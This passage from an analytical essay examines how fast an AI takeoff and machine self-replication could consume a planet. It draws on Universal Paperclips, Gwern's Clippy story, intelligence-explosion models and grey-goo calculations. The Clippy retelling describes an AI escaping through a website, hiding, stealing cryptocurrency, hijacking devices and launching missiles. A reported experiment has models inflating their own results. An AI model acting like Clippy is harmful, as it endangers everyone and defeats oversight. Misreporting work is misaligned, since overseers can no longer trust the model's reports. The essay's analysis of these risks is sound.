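### On the machine's side

In *Universal Paperclips*, the player takes the role of the machine, so no other character is there to object. Frank Lantz, the game's designer, had followed the debate about AI safety and thought it a perfect theme for a clicker game, because people who play such games already know what it is like to pursue an arbitrary goal ruthlessly. He described the game to PCGamesInsider.biz as "playable philosophy".

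Schmalzer argues that the game works because the player and the character do the same thing. Most games disguise their rules as something else, such as a plumber running through a magic kingdom, but here a person who follows rules to raise a number plays a computer that does the same. Schmalzer compares the effect to the "machine zone", a phrase the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll heard from slot-machine gamblers. They used it for a trance in which their worries, and even their awareness of their bodies, fade away. But Schmalzer doesn't think players ever fully experience the game as a computer would, because they need buttons and readable numbers, which a computer wouldn't.

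In the last phase, the player supervises the probes. They work better if the player trusts them with more independence, but some then stop caring about paperclips, which the game calls "value drift". These Drifters fight the loyal probes in their billions. When the Drifters have lost and no matter remains, their emperor offers the player exile in a new universe, where the game can start again. A player who refuses has to take the AI apart for its last metal, starting with the probes, then the drones, the factories and the computer's own memory, until only the original button and about a hundred inches of wire are left.

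The game's best joke about growth for its own sake is that the player spends hours building up the power to make paperclips, then can make a few more only by destroying it. The Vice reviewer felt fear and grief while doing this, and concluded that any goal defeats itself if someone pursues it with everything they have.

Yudkowsky praised *Universal Paperclips* in *Wired* for helping people understand what it is like to be something very far from human. Its players' behavior suggests that the game teaches more about people, and how easily they can stop asking what a goal is for. But players know that nobody is dying, and they can close the browser whenever they like. They also have no other goal to choose, because Lantz didn't include an option to spare the Earth.

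### Is the machine a company?

One critic quoted in *2017* found the game's parallel with capitalism hard to escape. Lantz agreed that consumerism was among its themes but said he wasn't trying to convey a specific message. Two months after the game came out, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang developed the comparison into an argument.

Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts from an example by Elon Musk. An AI built to pick strawberries keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and ends up destroying civilization to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang says technology companies really do behave like this, with total focus on one goal and no thought for the consequences. In his view, the strawberry picker does what every start-up would like to do, growing exponentially and destroying its competitors until it has a monopoly.

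Chiang also argues that the idea of superintelligence is too vague to imply any of this. A superintelligence could just as well be a kindly genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems nobody else can understand. He thinks that when people in Silicon Valley imagine it as a ruthless monopolist, they have made "a devil in their own image". He wants corporations to recognize what they are doing.

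The blogger Scott Alexander replied a month later in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He compared Chiang's reasoning to noticing that fusion power plants would resemble stars, declaring that stars are the real fusion power plants, and concluding that nobody will ever build a fusion plant. Stars and fusion plants share something important, but that has no bearing on whether engineers can build the plant. Likewise, a company can behave like a paperclip maximizer without making a real one less likely.

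Alexander is right about the logic. Chiang's essay may explain why the story appeals to billionaires, but a story can describe a real danger even if it flatters or exposes its audience. The essay also doesn't explain where the story came from, since Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford when he thought of the paperclips and Čapek was a satirist in Prague. Chiang's mathematician isn't a safe alternative, because a machine built to prove as many theorems as possible can always use more computers, and so more matter and energy.

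Chiang is more convincing about the first phase of Lantz's game, in which the AI is a company. It sells a product, sets a price, buys advertising and carries out a hostile takeover of its biggest rival. But a company needs customers and staff, so it can't get rid of everybody. When the AI releases the HypnoDrones, it gives up its customers and sales, and from then on it has no use for people. Corporate greed could take a machine that far, but the machine would need other powers to go further.

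Chiang later questioned whether an AI could gain those powers by improving itself. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he argued in the *New Yorker* that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more closely one examines the assumptions behind it.

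## Can an AI become superintelligent within days, as the stories assume?

Gwern Branwen's story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* is the best test of Chiang's doubt, because Branwen tried to write a takeoff that uses only known kinds of AI. The story's headings count the time since a researcher started a training run, from "1 Second" to "1 Century".

### From one second to one month

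In the section headed "1 Second", a researcher at a company called MoogleBook repeats an experiment because a reviewer wants error bars on his results. His program, HQU, starts from random code, tries out variations and keeps those that earn the most reward in simulated games. The run is below a legal size limit, so he doesn't have to give a month's notice or ask an ethics board. By "1 Minute" he is heading to the bars of San Francisco, expecting the run to be finished by the next afternoon. That timing isn't absurd, since DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play Go better than any human in less than a day.

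Within "1 Hour", HQU makes a slightly better choice than usual, and the benefits compound. Branwen doesn't say whether the choice was one line of code, a repaired bug, a faulty chip that allocated too many resources, or a design abandoned thirty years earlier. He compares HQU to a person who wins the genetic lottery.

In "1 Day," at three in the morning with nobody watching, HQU suddenly forms a concept of itself as an agent in a world. The story's researchers had expected this only from models at least a hundred times larger than the biggest in existence. HQU then reads an old web page about a paperclip-making AI called Clippy and begins to suspect that it is Clippy. It has no interest in paperclips, but it could give itself the highest score imaginable by seizing the computers that calculate its reward, so it copies itself to an outside machine through a badly written website.

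Clippy, as Branwen now calls it, could hide for years or even decades. Nobody has noticed its escape, so waiting would improve its chances. But Clippy can't be certain that it is undetected, and it wrongly guesses that it should hurry, which is part of the reason for the story's hard takeoff.

"1 Week" runs from one Friday to the next. Clippy steals several hundred million dollars in cryptocurrency, rents all the cloud computing it can get, and takes over about a billion internet-connected devices through a software flaw. A government AI raises the alarm, but its overseers decide to double-check. By Tuesday Clippy is training a larger successor, Clippy2, which starts running on Thursday, the same day the human world goes offline.

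By "1 Month", people no longer matter, partly because of microscopic machines, and Clippy launches the remaining nuclear missiles in case anyone elsewhere in space could threaten its score. The last three headings, "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century", have no text under them.

| When | What drives the jump | How large Branwen makes it |
|---|---|---|
| First night | A lucky training run | An ability expected only from models 100 times the size of the largest |
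| Saturday and Sunday | Stolen money buys computing power, which Clippy uses for search | More than 100 times the computing power |
| Sunday | A billion seized devices | More than 10,000 times the computing power |
| Tuesday to Thursday | A better training method and a larger successor | 1,000 times the size, and "7× smarter" |

### The diminishing returns in the story

Search here means simulating many courses of action and choosing the best. Branwen grants that it has diminishing returns. He suggests that each tenfold increase in computing power might add 200 points to Clippy's Elo rating, the measure of strength used in chess. Against an opponent that started out equal, the first increase would raise Clippy's chance of winning from 50 to about 76 per cent, the second to about 91 and the third to about 97.

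He treats size in the same way. Clippy2 is a thousand times as large as its predecessor but only seven times as smart, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7. The figure of seven is arbitrary, since base 10 would give 3 and base 2 about 10, and we have no unit of intelligence that favours one base over another.

Clippy overcomes this by using far more computing. HQU's original run took one day on 4,096 specialised processors, each worth at least eight ordinary devices. Branwen compares this with half a billion devices working for seven days, or about 100,000 times as much computing. Clippy doesn't have the devices until the third day, and Clippy2 is ready on the seventh, so a stricter count gives about 60,000 times, which is only slightly less on a logarithmic scale.

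But Clippy can do this only once, because after it has taken a billion devices, it can't find a hundred trillion more. A second jump of the same size would have to come from better software or new factories.

Much of Clippy's progress in the first week already comes from better software. On Tuesday the successor looks harmless, because a model of that size should take even the largest botnet (a network of hijacked computers) far too long to train. Then Clippy finds a training method that works the first time and is so efficient that decades of training take days. If "decades" means twenty years and "days" means the two from Tuesday to Thursday, this one discovery makes training about 3,600 times as efficient, or nearly twelve doublings.

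The story also assumes that there is plenty of computing power to take and that Clippy can use it. Branwen carefully accounts for the rented machines' poor connections. Clippy at first uses the machines for search, which needs little communication, and puts off training a new model. Later, its billion devices need several hours to exchange what they have learned from each batch of data. Branwen doesn't explain in the same detail how a model a thousand times larger can train over those connections.

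Clippy rarely has to wait for physical processes. It learns from text, code and simulated games, and its successor needs only a few seconds of practice to control a robot body. Nothing in the plot requires a laboratory until the microscopic machines appear. The week of hacking is much more plausible than the month that follows, because an AI could make large gains in software and still need years to design such machines.

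### Why improvement might speed up

I. J. Good made his case for an intelligence explosion in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every person at all such activities could design still better machines. His argument doesn't establish how long each step would take.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes a later version that does, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who built on the work of the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research. When AIs as capable as people take over the research, the first doubling still takes two years. After that they think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' work in one year, and the next in six months. The total is

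2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

after which computers would be infinitely fast. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent that, but he points out that today's computers are so far from physical limits that progress could go a very long way first. Even this extreme argument starts with a step of two years. It also treats all research as thinking, as though nobody had to build a chip factory.

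In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the question with the economist Robin Hanson on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might go from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or even hours. He argued that human brains are not vastly larger than chimpanzee brains, yet people went to the Moon, so a modest improvement in design can have huge effects. He thought an AI that could improve its own design would repeat that jump many times. Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small innovations, which spread between groups through trade and imitation, so he saw no reason why one machine in a basement should outgrow everyone else combined.

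Hanson also thought change could be fast. According to figures Hutter cites, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson thought superhuman machines might shorten the doubling time to a month or even a week. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one machine could accelerate alone. Branwen's plot works only if Yudkowsky is right, because Clippy must find its improvements before anybody else has them.

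The research organisation Forethought has since tried to quantify the loop. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, separates the loop in which AI improves AI software from slower loops in which it designs better chips or produces more of them. Only the software loop is relevant to a takeoff within days, since factories take years to build.

A simple equation shows when that loop speeds up. Let *r* be the number of times that software doubles in efficiency whenever the total research effort behind it doubles. If one doubling of software takes a time *T*, the next takes

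*T*(next) = *T* × 2^(1/*r* − 1).

As the easy ideas run out, each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. But software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so they do twice as much work a day. When *r* is greater than 1, the work done per day grows faster than the work needed, so each doubling takes less time than the last. When *r* is less than 1, the software still improves, but each doubling takes longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

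| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | 84 years |
| 0.8 | Takes 19 per cent longer | 2 years |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 300 days |
| 1.2 | Takes 11 per cent less time | 188 days |
| 2 | Takes 29 per cent less time | 99 days |

If the first doubling took a month, all ten would take nearly 60 days, even if new ideas never got harder to find and each doubling therefore took half as long as the last. Acceleration alone can't produce a takeoff within a week unless the first doubling takes only days.

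In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated how quickly AI software becomes more efficient. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023 (plausible range 5 to 14 months). The cost of running models of equal quality halved about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware got cheaper and profit margins shrank. Overall, they estimated that software efficiency doubles roughly every six months. At that rate, the twelve doublings that Clippy goes through between Tuesday and Thursday would take six years.

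They also found that software efficiency has probably been growing faster than the research effort behind it, which corresponds to *r* above 1. They concluded that if AI could do all AI research, it might produce dramatically better systems within months on a fixed supply of chips. The two main obstacles they discuss are that experiments need computing power and that each new generation of AI may need months of training. They think more efficient algorithms could reduce both, since a discovery that lets training use less computing power does the same for the next experiment.

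Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer and technology forecaster, disagrees. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than current data suggest just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology, and says he could be the next forecaster to underestimate it. These estimates differ so much partly because nobody can measure research effort or software quality directly. Counting researchers leaves out the computing power they use, and measuring efficiency leaves out abilities that earlier models lacked.

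Nobody knows how far the loop could run before software became as efficient as it can get. In a discussion of another Forethought model, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a co-author called the estimates of that limit especially speculative. He agreed it was a fair criticism that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely. That uncertainty affects how big an explosion would get more than how long its first steps would take.

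### Fast thinking and slow experiments

A takeoff is a rise in the AI's ability, so a takeoff that lasts days need not transform the world in days. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues that a hard takeoff could disrupt society less than a slow one, since a very intelligent machine would act with more skill. The argument holds only if the machine's makers gave it good values, which they fail to do in these stories.

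Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computers run faster or become more numerous, from an intelligence explosion, in which the minds running on them become more capable. If a whole simulated society ran a thousand times faster, its members would notice nothing unusual, but people outside would soon be unable to follow what it was doing.

On the Monday, Clippy learns at up to a billion seconds per second, or nearly 32 years of experience for every second that passes. Branwen gets this figure from a billion devices that each run at about normal speed. A billion people who each think for one second don't produce the same result as one person who thinks for 32 years, because they can't build on conclusions that haven't been reached yet.

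Some work also can't go any faster, however fast the machine thinks. Branwen mentions Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to explain why human checkers slow down the government's AI. The rule applies just as well to Clippy. If a fraction *p* of a project can't be accelerated and the AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the whole project goes

1 / (*p* + (1 − *p*)/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose an AI thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, but a tenth of the project consists of waiting for experiments. The project then goes only 9.9 times as fast, and no increase in thinking speed could push it past ten. If the waiting takes up a hundredth of the project, the gain is about 91 times.

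Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, found a similar limit in a simulation where an agent looks for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. A more intelligent agent is more likely to choose a useful test, but it can't finish the test any sooner. An agent that chose well on its own judgement 90 per cent of the time could be at most nine times as fast as one that did so 10 per cent of the time, and in the simulation it was 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast. Even an agent that always chose well needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, compared with 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster, as on a computer.

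The ceiling follows largely from how Luuk set up the model. In it, no agent can choose better than perfectly, reason its way to an answer without a test, or invent a quicker test. Still, the two times for the perfect chooser show how much the pace depends on the subject of the research. Discoveries could take a machine a hundred times as long in a chemistry laboratory as in software testing.

Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, explains why simulation often can't replace the laboratory. To discover new properties of a material, a computer has to calculate in finer detail than the process it is studying, and that usually takes longer than the process itself. Hardware that relies on new physical effects therefore has to wait for real experiments. Takahashi makes an exception for a machine whose design is far from the best possible, because it can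 improve a great deal without changing its hardware. Branwen's plot falls almost entirely under that exception. The software of 2022 may well have had that much room for improvement, but a person or an AI still had to find the improvements.

An experiment in AI research is usually a training run, which needs chips and time rather than a laboratory. Even a thousand brilliant researchers would have to take turns running experiments if they shared one cluster of computers.

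### How much AI research AI can do

By late 2026, AI companies were publishing figures on how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers the tasks that its researchers hand to coding agents. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share that agents finished unaided rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent that involved launching one, and 25 per cent that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

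These success rates have almost tripled on the longer tasks in seven months. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warned that changes in their choices might explain some of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). A success rate also doesn't measure how much faster the research as a whole moves. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

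Where new ideas come from matters more to a self-improvement loop. According to Infobae, the researchers who handled the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, researchers in the same area said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Those who worked on later training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead in ideas for much longer.

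At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, Claude leads 26 per cent of AI research and development work and takes some part in over 90 per cent, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed its staff and concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The blog thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times for this speedup. METR thought that AI probably explained most of it, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent development from speeding up further. Outsiders can't check the conclusion about bottlenecks, because Anthropic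 redacted that analysis.

METR also ran a small experiment that avoids the problem of researchers choosing their own tasks. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same training program run faster, using one of two Claude models that METR assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. They were therefore about 1.8 times as fast, on a task where the result can be measured by timing the program.

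Agents do much worse when they have to find the idea themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that closely resembles Clippy's situation on Tuesday. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had to invent a better way of training an AI. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

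Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but its version made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after equal training times, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both wrote reports that made their methods look newer and more useful than they were. Newer models that had probably learned about the human method during training still couldn't fully match it, because they had trouble carrying it out.

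This result covers one method and a handful of attempts, and Owen and Bye stress that the models did far better than they would have a year earlier. Two case studies gave similar results. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents can now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify, but can't yet do open-ended research.

The inflated reports are a problem for the self-improvement loop. Clippy predicts how its successor will turn out, commits most of its computers based on that prediction, and is right. An AI that mistook a chance result for progress would build its next version on an improvement that didn't exist. If nobody checked, the errors would compound along with any real improvements.

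Branwen's emphasis on software has some support, since Eth and Davidson credit better software with much of the progress in AI so far. But researchers find better software by running experiments, which need many chips, so it makes sense that Clippy steals its chips before it makes its big discovery.

### Are days plausible?

Even if *r* were as high as 2, the first doubling would have to take about two days for software to become a thousand times as efficient within a week. That is 86 times as fast as the six months that Eth and Davidson estimate. METR measured a speed-up of about twofold. The 86-fold and twofold figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the gap between them is far too wide for that to matter.

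The best reply is that a speed-up of two comes from AI that still needs people. A project that is 90 per cent automated has to wait for people to do the rest, so the pace could jump when the last human task is automated. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after full automation, a company could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones today. That makes an acceleration of much more than two quite likely at some point, and it may not be far off. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). But chips would take longer to add than AI researchers, and the company expects computing power to become a tighter constraint as other bottlenecks disappear.

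Branwen could also answer that his takeoff begins with a fluke, which averages don't rule out. A training run can indeed turn out far better than anybody expected, but such luck explains only the first night. The rest of the week depends on Clippy finding a training method thousands of times better than the best one people have, without a single failed attempt.

An AI is therefore unlikely to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days with the methods that companies use now. A takeoff over months is a serious possibility, and one over a few years is even more plausible, particularly since METR found no sign of the process slowing down.

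The stories may still be right about how the end of a takeoff would feel. In the last row of the table, where *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes 30 days, ten doublings take 99 days. The first seven take 93 days, and the last three take less than six. A story that began after the seventh doubling could accurately describe a machine becoming eight times as efficient within a week, but its characters would already have had three months to notice the takeoff.

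## How quickly could self-copying machines consume a planet?

An AI needs machines to take the Earth apart, however fast it thinks. In stories, these machines usually build more of themselves until there are enough. The engineer K. Eric Drexler calculated how quickly this might happen in *Engines of Creation* (1986), in a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes at length.

Drexler imagined a replicator smaller than a living cell, with arms that assemble molecules, a tape of instructions and a simple computer. He estimated that the parts would take fewer than 150 million atoms, then allowed a billion to be safe. A fast enzyme processes almost a million molecules a second. If the replicator placed atoms at the same rate, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions.

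Drexler then imagined one replicator in a bottle of chemicals. Working alone, it would make 36 copies in ten hours, but the copies make copies too, so the bottle would hold more than 68 billion. They would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. Four hours later they would outweigh the Sun and all the planets combined, although Drexler noted that the bottle would have run out of chemicals long before.

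His arithmetic is right. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so the replicators need 138 doublings to match the Earth's mass, which would take 38 hours. Making the first machine ten times as heavy would save only about three doublings, but if each doubling took ten times as long, so would the whole process.

If a one-tonne machine and its descendants doubled in number every hour, their total mass would equal that of the Earth in three days, the Sun in under four days, and all the ordinary matter in the observable universe in 167 hours, just under a week. A writer can have a machine consume the universe "within days" using only this calculation and an assumed doubling time of about an hour.

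Bacteria show that such doubling times are possible while the food lasts. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* makes a similar point with fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, but calls the analogy weak evidence about AI. Machines also wear out, as *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out, but this would slow growth only moderately. If every machine broke down after making two copies, the number built would still grow by a factor of 1.62 in each copying period, instead of 2, and a doubling would take 44 per cent longer. Raw materials, energy and heat are much more serious obstacles.

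### Eating the living surface

Later in the book, Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" able to eat anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he wrote that he should have chosen "a less appealingly alliterative term". He had meant to present a worst case alongside the benefits of nanotechnology, but the public had come to associate the whole field with swarms of tiny robots.

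By then, Drexler thought of molecular manufacturing as a desktop factory that doesn't copy itself. Such a factory would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. He called grey goo an obsolete distraction, though he accepted that physical law doesn't forbid it. His argument is a good reason to doubt that grey goo would come from a laboratory accident, but it is weaker against a runaway AI, which might have a use for such a replicator and be able to design it.

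In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), Robert Freitas, then a scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to calculate how fast grey goo could spread. He considered machines that eat living things, which supply both carbon and fuel. All life on Earth weighs about five trillion tonnes, 23 per cent of it carbon.

The smallest replicator Freitas could envision has about 70 million atoms and takes at least 100 seconds to copy itself. He thought copying in one second was probably not achievable, because arms moving that fast would overheat and make mistakes. If the replicators copied themselves every 100 seconds and nothing else slowed them, they would use up the biosphere in 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

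The first limit on their speed is transport. Tiny machines drifting on the wind at ten metres a second would take about a month to spread worldwide from one place. An attacker could shorten that to six hours by scattering them from aircraft at ten thousand evenly spaced points, or to 40 minutes with a million points.

Scarce elements could also slow copying. The nanomachine designs of the time contained far more sulphur than living things do, and collecting enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. A designer could probably avoid most of that delay by choosing other materials.

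Waste heat is much harder to avoid. Drexler had estimated that building a kilogram of such machinery would release about 100 megajoules. The Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate of

*P* = 4π*R*²*εσT*⁴,

where *R* is the Earth's radius, *T* its surface temperature, *ε* a measure of how well the surface radiates and *σ* a physical constant. The faster the replicators work, the hotter the surface has to become, and at some point they boil or burn their own food. The table gives the shortest times for converting the biosphere that this calculation allows. Freitas ignored the greenhouse effect, so his Earth has an average temperature of only 8 °C before the replicators start.

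| Average surface temperature | At 100 megajoules per kilogram | At 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | About 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | About 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100 °C, where water boils | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| 227 °C, where wood can catch fire | 3 to 4 days | 5 minutes |

Drexler thought an energy use of 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, if the chemical steps wasted almost no energy. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. Living things, after billions of years of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they take from the air.

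The heat limit also ends exponential growth very early. If the replicators need 100 megajoules per kilogram and have to keep the Earth below 27 °C, they can double every 100 seconds only until they weigh 50 million tonnes, about 0.001 per cent of the mass of all life. After that, their total power can't rise, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and they still need about 17 doublings to reach that mass.

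Freitas considered several kinds of attack and concluded that people could detect all of them early. Replicators that ate the biosphere in 20 months would warm the Earth by about 4 °C, and satellites could pick out their hot spots. Slower replicators would give off less heat, but they would take many years, and plants would grow back behind them. Replicators feeding on methane under the sea would noticeably warm the water near the seabed once their total mass reached 20,000 tonnes, less than a billionth of the mass of carbon available to them.

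But his fastest case leaves very little time to respond. He imagined "grey dust", solar-powered machines that float in the air and build copies from carbon dioxide. After nearly two days of doubling they would block one per cent of the sunlight, and three and a half hours later they would block nearly all of it. Their growth would then stop accelerating because they would be shading one another. Freitas proposed releasing 88,000 tonnes of defensive robots from a million sites to catch them with fine nets, filtering the whole atmosphere in sweeps of about a day each. This defence would work only if somebody had already built it, with technology as advanced as the attacker's.

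Self-copying machines could also kill people without consuming them. Freitas considered replicators that multiply quietly, then stop copying and only destroy. He estimated that about 40 grams of them in a human body could kill within a second. So in a story, everybody could be dead within days, even if the machines had barely begun to convert the planet.

### The rest of the Earth

The biosphere weighs about a billionth as much as the planet, and the rock underneath contains almost no fuel. Freitas calculated that "grey lichen", machines made of rock and powered by sunlight, could make about 60,000 tonnes of new machinery a second if they covered all the land. After 2.6 years they would weigh as much as all life on Earth and would have converted the top centimetre of the continents. At that rate, converting the whole planet would take about three billion years.

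Taking the Earth apart also means lifting it against its own gravity. For a ball of uniform density with mass *M* and radius *R*, the energy required is

*U* = 3*GM*²/(5*R*),

where *G* is the gravitational constant. This gives 2.2 × 10³² joules for the Earth, and the dense core raises the figure to about 2.5 × 10³². That is 42 megajoules per kilogram, nearly as much as a kilogram of petrol releases when it burns. The Sun gives off that much energy in about a week. But the Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and the light it does catch would take some 45 million years to add up to the same amount.

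An AI could instead convert the planet's rock in place. This would avoid most of the lifting, but the chemistry would still need energy. Suppose its machines doubled in number every hour and used 100 megajoules per kilogram of rock. In the last hour they would convert half of the Earth, which would require more than 200 times the Sun's total power output. If all the heat escaped through a surface the size of the Earth's, that surface would be at about 230,000 °C, some 40 times as hot as the Sun's surface.

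The machines would have to work slowly enough that their own heat didn't melt them. Freitas took the softening point of sapphire, about 1,800 °C, as roughly the highest temperature any such machine could withstand. A planet-sized surface at 1,700 °C would take about 42,000 years to radiate the heat from converting the whole Earth. It would take about 42 years if the machines used nearly waste-free chemistry, which nobody knows how to achieve.

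An AI might be able to take the Earth apart faster by blowing it to pieces, because the debris would carry the heat away. It would still have to gather a week's worth of the Sun's output, deliver it to one planet and then collect the debris. Spreading the machines out would also ease the heat limit, because a larger area sheds heat faster. That favours starting with a small planet close to the Sun and using it to build solar collectors.

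### Mercury in 31 years

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out a schedule for dismantling a planet. They chose Mercury as the raw material for a Dyson swarm, the cloud of solar collectors described earlier, which would power the launch of probes to other galaxies. Mercury is rich in metal, and lifting all of its material into space takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which is about what the Sun gives off in 80 minutes and less than a hundredth of what the Earth would require.

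In their plan, machines on Mercury mine rock and throw it into space, factories turn it into solar collectors, and the collectors beam power back for more mining. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. A third of the sunlight that falls on the collectors reaches Mercury as usable power, and a tenth of that power lifts material. Half of the material is suitable for collectors. Turning rock into a working collector in the right orbit takes five years.

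On these assumptions, Mercury disappears in 31 years and 85 days, and most of it goes in the last four years. A rough calculation gives a similar time. In five years, a square kilometre of collectors supplies enough energy to lift the material for about 670 more. Surrounding the Sun at Mercury's distance takes 42 million billion square kilometres of collectors. Starting from one square kilometre, the area exceeds that after multiplying by 670 six times, which takes 30 years.

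The five-year processing delay limits the swarm's growth more than energy does, since energy is plentiful so near the Sun. With no delay, the swarm would double about every two days on the same figures and be complete in under four months. The video channel Kurzgesagt made a popular version of the plan and concluded that the swarm could be complete in a decade, although its figure of about 60 doublings of a month each gives five years. The answer depends almost entirely on how long it takes to make a collector, and nobody has made one from Mercury's rock.

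Armstrong and Sandberg say the details matter little as long as the loop works. They are right about the size of the first solar panels, since starting with a thousandth of the panel area would add only about one round, but heat is a weak point in the plan. The title of a critique, *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, also suggests this. Nine-tenths of the plan's power is either used to process the material or lost. If the machines used that power on Mercury's surface during the plan's last four years, the surface would be at more than 10,000 °C, about twice as hot as the Sun's.

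Refineries in orbit would solve most of this problem, but the launchers would stay on Mercury and waste energy as heat. If they lost only a tenth as much energy as they gave to the rock, a surface at 1,700 °C would need about 80 years to get rid of the heat. Mercury would also shrink as it was mined, leaving less surface to cool it. Very efficient launchers or enormous radiators could shorten this time. Dismantling Mercury within decades therefore looks possible, though 31 years is optimistic.

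The time needed to consume a planet is counted only from when fully automatic mines and factories exist. The two authors thought self-copying machines were plausible within the next few millennia. They reasoned that people can eventually do anything nature does, such as growing an oak from a one-gram acorn. With less optimistic engineering, copying can take much longer. In 1980, Freitas described a self-copying space probe with a 500-tonne replicator that needed 500 years to make a copy, mostly because it gathered fuel so slowly.

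### How quickly industry could double

A runaway AI would have to begin with the factories that people already have. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how quickly those factories could multiply if AI and robots did all the work. He used the US government's 2017 tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. A robot factory needs steel, the steelworks needs electricity, and the power station needs steel and robots. John von Neumann, who also designed a self-copying machine, worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such interdependent industries can grow together.

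The principle is simple if we imagine a single product, machinery that makes more machinery. If its net output each year, after replacing whatever wears out, is a fraction *g* of the existing stock, and all of it goes back into growth, the stock doubles every

(ln 2)/*g* years.

To double in a year, every $100 worth of machinery has to produce new machinery at a rate of about $69 a year. Today's economy falls far short of this because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and extra factories would have no workers.

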